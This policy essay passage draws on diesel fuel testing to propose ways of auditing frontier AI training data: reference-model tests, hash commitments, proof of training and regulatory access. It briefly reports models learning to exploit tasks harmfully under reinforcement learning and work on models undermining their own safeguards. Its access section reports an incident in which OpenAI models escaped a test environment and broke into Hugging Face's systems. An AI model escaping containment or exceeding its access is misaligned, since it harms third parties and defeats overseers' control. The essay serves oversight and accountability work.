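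### Samples, mixtures and later training

A small reference model can be trained on only a small part of a frontier dataset. The smallest model in *DataComp-LM* is trained on 8.2 billion tokens, which would be 0.08 percent of a 10-trillion-token dataset. If someone had planted 250 harmful documents in that dataset, a random sample of this size would contain none of them about 80 percent of the time.

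A laboratory could improve its chances of detecting a problem by using a classifier to collect suspicious documents and training the reference model on a sample rich in them. Rare knowledge might then make up enough of the sample for a small model to learn it. The lubricity test for diesel similarly produces visible wear quickly. But the model may learn more from this sample than it would from the full dataset in its normal proportions, and the test would miss any document that the classifier overlooked.

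Mixing datasets causes a further problem, because two datasets could each contain too little of a subject for a model to learn it, yet contain enough together. Sulphur limits for diesel avoid this problem, since a blend of two diesels that each meet the limit also meets it. With training data, the laboratory would have to test the final mixture, and test it again if the developer changed the proportions.

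The effect of data also depends on the rest of the model's training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned from their own attempts at a task. In one task, two models without safety training learned to exploit it harmfully, while safety-trained models of the same size rarely or never did. In other tasks, safety training could have the opposite effect. A pretraining dataset could pass the reference test and still contribute to a harmful habit that appears only after reinforcement learning.

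Chen and colleagues found that differences between datasets accounted for 33 percent of the variation in whether misbehaviour appeared, and differences between models for 19 percent. Another 40 percent came from particular combinations of dataset and model, or from noise. A standard fuel test would be much less useful if its results depended this much on the car.

Hidden traits are an extreme case, because they pass most easily between versions of the same model, so an unrelated reference model would usually miss them. If the developer provided a copy of its own model, the laboratory could fine-tune that instead. This would be a sensible check on distilled data, but each developer's data would then be tested on a different model, and nobody could compare the results directly.

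### Data tuned to the test

Refiners can use additives to raise diesel's score on the cetane test, which is usually harmless because the fuel also ignites sooner in cars. But a developer could adjust training data to score better when tested on a small reference model without making the final model any safer.

In a data-quality competition, an entrant can cheat by adding the test questions to the training data. Li and colleagues therefore ask entrants to report any overlap and plan to check the highest-scoring entries. Tuning data to the tests in less blatant ways is an ordinary research technique. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) discusses work that selects documents by their closeness to the tests that will be used to judge the model.

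For hazards, developers have the opposite incentive, which is to make the reference model score low. A developer who knew the questions could remove only the documents that helped to answer them and leave equally dangerous material on related subjects. A developer could also add so much harmless text that the reference model would not learn the hazardous material but the full-sized model still would. This might happen by accident, because developers have good reasons to add harmless text.

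Keeping the test questions secret would make it harder to tailor data to them, and the regulator could publish a practice set on the same subjects so that honest developers could check their data. The laboratory could also choose its seeds and samples only after the developer had committed to a dataset. Using reference models of several sizes would make dilution harder to hide. Developers could still train their own reference models and adjust the data until it passed, so the regulator would need to test some finished models to check whether the reference results still predicted their results.

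### A trial for hazards

Nobody appears to have run an equivalent of *DataDecide* for dangerous abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved, and how this changes with scale. The computation required is a large part of the problem. *DataDecide* took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, although its largest models had only 1 billion parameters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which studies how unsafe behaviour passes between models, could alter the pretraining data only for a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

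A convincing trial would use a harmless subject, such as a specialised branch of medicine, in place of a hazardous one. The organisers would prepare many datasets with different amounts of knowledge about that subject, including some in which it was scattered or disguised. Several laboratories would test the datasets blind with reference models and publish their verdicts. Another group would then train much larger models on the same datasets, with normal fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and measure what those models could do.

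The test should be judged by how often it passes a dataset that gives the large model the forbidden ability, so ranking 80 percent of pairs correctly would not be enough. If the true rate of such mistakes were 5 percent, the chance of seeing none in 59 harmful datasets would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. The laboratories would therefore have to catch all of about 60 harmful datasets to show with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than one in 20. With only 25 harmful datasets, catching all of them would still be consistent with missing one in nine.

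The trial should also include harmless datasets, because without them a test that rejected everything would appear to work perfectly. The organisers would have to repeat part of the trial as models grew and training methods improved, because a reference model that predicted how data affected one generation of models might not do so for the next.

A trial is most likely to succeed with specialised factual knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and researchers do not yet fully understand how the content of training data produces new abilities. A good result for virology would justify a reference test for virology data, but hacking would need a separate trial.

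## Checking what went into a training run

Any test of a dataset assumes that the laboratory has received the data the developer trained on. A property is auditable if an outsider can confirm it without relying on the developer's word. A property can be easy to measure but not auditable. For example, anyone with the files can count the tokens in a dataset exactly, but a regulator who receives only the total cannot check it.

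### Sealed samples

Diesel changes hands several times between the refinery and the car, and each buyer has a reason to check what the seller delivered. Its composition is also hard to keep secret, because anyone can buy a litre and send it to a laboratory.

The shipping trade also keeps physical evidence. Under MARPOL, a supplier must provide a sample of at least 400 ml with each delivery of fuel. Representatives of the supplier and the ship sign the label on the sealed bottle, and the ship keeps the sample for at least 12 months. If an engine fails three months later, a laboratory can test the sample for substances that nobody suspected at delivery.

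Training data rarely leaves the company that uses it. A developer collects and prepares the data and trains on it before selling anything. Customers then receive the model's answers or, with an open-weight model, its parameters. They don't normally receive the dataset, so outsiders rarely have a chance to keep a sample.

Training data should be easier to check than fuel in one respect, because training does not use up a dataset the way an engine burns fuel. At about four bytes of text per token, 10 trillion tokens take up roughly 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. A developer could therefore keep all the text instead of a sample, though pictures and video would need far more space. It is harder to prove that the stored copy is what went into the model.

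The table lists the main ways to check a training run. The maturity ratings mostly follow Ansari, who assessed 20 hardware-related methods in April 2026.

| Means of checking | What it can confirm | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own records | whether the declared figures agree with one another | in use |
| Cloud companies' records | the most compute a customer could have used | deployable |
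| Electricity metering | the rough scale of computation at a site | deployable for rough estimates |
| Tamper-resistant counters in chips | the number of operations | needs research |
| Dataset fingerprint | that data has not changed since the developer recorded it | routine for files, needs research to link to chips |
| Proof of training | that the recorded data produced a particular model | needs research |
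| Inspectors on site | whatever their access allows them to see | deployable |

Only three of Ansari's 20 methods could directly confirm which data a developer used, and he rates all three as needing research. Most of the others concern chips.

### Records, chips and electricity

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy consumption. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare compute estimates based on the chips, the model's architecture and the electricity used. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a provider had broken the rules, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. They acknowledge that the comparison cannot expose fraud, since the provider supplies all the figures.

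A cloud company's records are better evidence because they come from someone other than the developer. The company already logs how many chips a customer used, and for how long, for billing. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of power and network use. Ansari cites classifiers that did this with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, though only when the customer cooperated.

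These records give only an upper limit on the computing used in a run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. They are also hard for the EU to demand. Erben and colleagues note that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, and suggest that providers could instead volunteer their cloud records as proof of compliance. When a developer owns its data centre, the check again relies on the developer's own records.

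Electricity is a rough check that does not depend on the developer's software. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with about 10 megawatts, or a kilowatt per chip, so the run would use

7 × 10⁶ chip-hours × 1 kW = 7 × 10⁶ kWh, or 7 gigawatt-hours

If a site's meter showed 7 gigawatt-hours and the developer had declared a single run of 10²⁴ operations, the regulator would have good reason to ask what used the rest of the electricity. It could have gone to innocent work such as climate simulations, which also draw a lot of power for long periods. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training.

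Inspectors would also have to find the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, used public sources to locate the facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It could trace about 78 percent of the chips to the company that owned them. Knowing the owner helps a regulator contact the company, but it helps less with inspections, which require the chips' location.

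Chips such as the H100 already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, not as evidence. A tamper-resistant version would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. Even a perfect counter would not show what data the developer used.

### Fingerprints of a dataset

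A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that software computes from a file. Changing one letter produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. (MinHash fingerprints, by contrast, are similar for similar documents.) A developer could use hashes to commit to a dataset without revealing it:

1. Before training, software computes a 256-bit hash of every document.
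2. It joins the hashes in pairs, computes a hash of each pair, and repeats this until one number is left.
3. The developer lodges that number with the regulator, who records the date.
4. Later, an inspector asks for documents chosen at random. With each one, the developer supplies the other hashes needed to recompute the final number.

If the result matches, the document was in the recorded dataset and nobody has altered it since. For 10 billion documents, the pairing takes 34 rounds, because 2³⁴ is the first power of two above 10 billion. The inspector therefore needs 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte, for each document checked.

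Erben and colleagues recommend that providers notify the Commission of a very large run when they commit the chips to it, typically a few days to two weeks before training begins. That would also be a sensible time to lodge the hash. If the developer later changed the data, it would lodge a new hash.

The hash serves the same purpose as the seal on a fuel sample, but someone still has to keep the dataset. If the developer deletes it, the regulator cannot recover the text from the hash. The procedure is also better at proving that a document is present than that hazardous material is absent. To check for absence, the inspector would have to search the whole dataset and recognise what is hazardous, which is difficult.

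Reinforcement learning also complicates checking, because the model produces much of the data during training as it attempts tasks. A hash lodged in advance could cover the tasks and the scoring software, but the developer would have to record the attempts during the run.

### Proving that the data produced the model

A hash identifies a dataset but does not show that a model was trained on it. Ansari describes proof of learning, a method from Jia and colleagues that could show this. The developer saves the model's parameters at intervals and records the data used between saves. A verifier loads one save, repeats the training on the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the next save.

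The verifier can check a run by repeating only a random sample of its segments. If a run has 1,000 segments and the records are wrong for 5 percent of them, repeating 60 gives a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, of finding at least one error. Those 60 segments take 6 percent of the original compute. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, repeating them would take 1,000 H100s about two and a half weeks at 40 percent utilisation, so the laboratory would need a substantial cluster of its own.

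The two results will rarely be identical. Chips round their numbers, and the rounding errors differ when thousands of chips add up results in a different order, so the verifier needs a tolerance. A committee could measure it as fuel laboratories measure *R*, by having several teams repeat the same segment on their own equipment. This seems one of the more promising places to borrow from ISO 4259, because the repetition of a computation is much better defined than the hazardousness of a document.

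Shavit, whose work Ansari also discusses, proposes that the chips save hashes of the parameters during training. Inspectors would take the logs from a sample of chips and check them on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but Shavit considers them too inefficient for runs of this size.

Another approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside the chip that even the chip's owner cannot easily inspect or alter. In principle, it could certify that a developer had not used a prohibited dataset, without showing the regulator any data. The versions that Ansari reviewed could not protect work spread over several AI chips, and frontier runs use thousands.

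Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include sending inspectors, four include proof of training, and three include repeating declared work.

### Inspectors on site

With existing technology, inspectors can count chips, compare logs with electricity bills, interview engineers and run a search on a dataset where it is stored. But they cannot watch a run continuously, and they depend on what the developer or the law allows them to examine. Ansari cites a proposal for four levels of assurance in AI audits. The strictest level, which its proposers say nobody can yet carry out, would add short-notice inspections, tests that destroy sample chips, and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception.

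The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues has the clearest rules on access to data. The advance report on any run above 10²² operations would have to include all the training code and data. Staff of the agreement's technical body would examine the data under supervision, at the training facility or through an approved secure connection. The system would log their access, and they could not take away data or storage devices. If the developer did not give them enough access, the body could refuse to permit the run.

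American and Chinese inspectors would be present at the facility, and both would have to approve each run in writing. Training data would be fully auditable, since two rival governments would each see it directly. The process would also be slow, and either government could stop a run for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Who can look today

The European Commission has had the strongest legal powers since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists them by article of the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and request access to it (Article 92), order corrections (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). A provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information, as Stan reported in August.

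The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to say that a declared dataset is incomplete. But its evaluation unit had just 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

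These powers cover training data only indirectly. Providers must document the type and origin of their data and how they selected and cleaned it. The Commission can request that documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 mentions access to the model, including source code, but not to the dataset. Apparently no one has tested whether a request for "information" could extend to the dataset.

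The Act is more direct about high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Article 74 gives national authorities full access to these systems' training data where their work requires it. A national inspector may therefore get a clearer right to examine a recruitment firm's dataset than the AI Office has to examine a frontier developer's. However, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028.

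In the United States, some outsiders have access by invitation. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff work there with company equipment, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that embedded evaluators should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. That could include training data, but neither Anthropic nor METR appears to have said publicly that the team may examine it.

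OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also asks whether training encourages this behaviour, so the team will look at the training process, within agreed limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Neither project includes inspecting pretraining data.

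NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to.

Access during development is still better than testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final tests could not have caught an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development. The same reasoning supports checking data before training, though none of these agreements appears to provide for it.

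### Trade secrets, copyright and privacy

Developers treat their choice of training data and its proportions as trade secrets, and an inspector who learned an effective mix would remember it. Anthropic describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive and says it gives evaluators deep access partly because it cannot publish everything.

The public then has to trust the evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Even so, another laboratory could not repeat the assessment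 from the published report, whereas a second fuel laboratory can repeat a test on the sealed sample.

Copyright and privacy law can limit how long a developer keeps the evidence. The EU's copyright exception for text and data mining lets companies keep their copies of protected works only as long as the mining requires. It is unclear whether the exception covers storing a dataset for years in case an inspector asks for it. EU privacy law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary, and people can sometimes demand its deletion.

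The hashing procedure would handle deletions fairly well. A developer could erase one person's document and keep its hash, and inspectors could still verify all the others. Nobody could examine the erased document again, so a regulator would need to limit how many documents a developer could erase, or require someone independent to check each one first.

Scher and colleagues expect training data to include health records, banking details, trade secrets and classified material, so they propose supervision and logs. They still list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their agreement. A less intrusive arrangement would let an inspector send an approved search program to the dataset and receive only counts of the documents it flagged. That would protect secrets well, but the inspector could not read those documents to check whether the program had flagged them correctly.

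### Who would be the laboratory

Fuel laboratories can obtain accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. A national accreditation body reviews their staff, equipment and methods, and often their results in comparisons with other laboratories. No equivalent appears to exist for inspecting frontier training data, and creating one would be difficult before laboratories have a reference test to perform. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, makes the related point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

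The AI Office has legal authority but few staff. METR and Apollo have relevant expertise but rely on the developers' consent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access and METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself disclosed. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to decline the work. This is a strong objection to treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker one to using it as a source of evidence, since its report did reveal how much Anthropic had removed.

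Funding raises the same problem of independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it accepted free use of the company's models. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. A charity might manage that much work occasionally, but not for every large training run. Under the treaty draft, the governments on the executive council would pay for the technical body.

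Checking data would also cost a larger share of the product's value than checking fuel does. A full analysis of marine fuel costs less than 0.038 percent of the price of a 1,000-tonne delivery. For a training run costing, say, $500 million, the same share would be $190,000, perhaps enough to pay one specialist for a year. Repeating 6 percent of the run would cost about $30 million at the same computing prices.

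A levy on developers could cover such costs, and a public body, rather than the developer, could choose the laboratory. Fuel sellers choose and pay their own laboratories, which works tolerably because a buyer can have the sealed sample tested elsewhere. Developers could reasonably be allowed to do the same once a second laboratory can open the same dataset and repeat the test.
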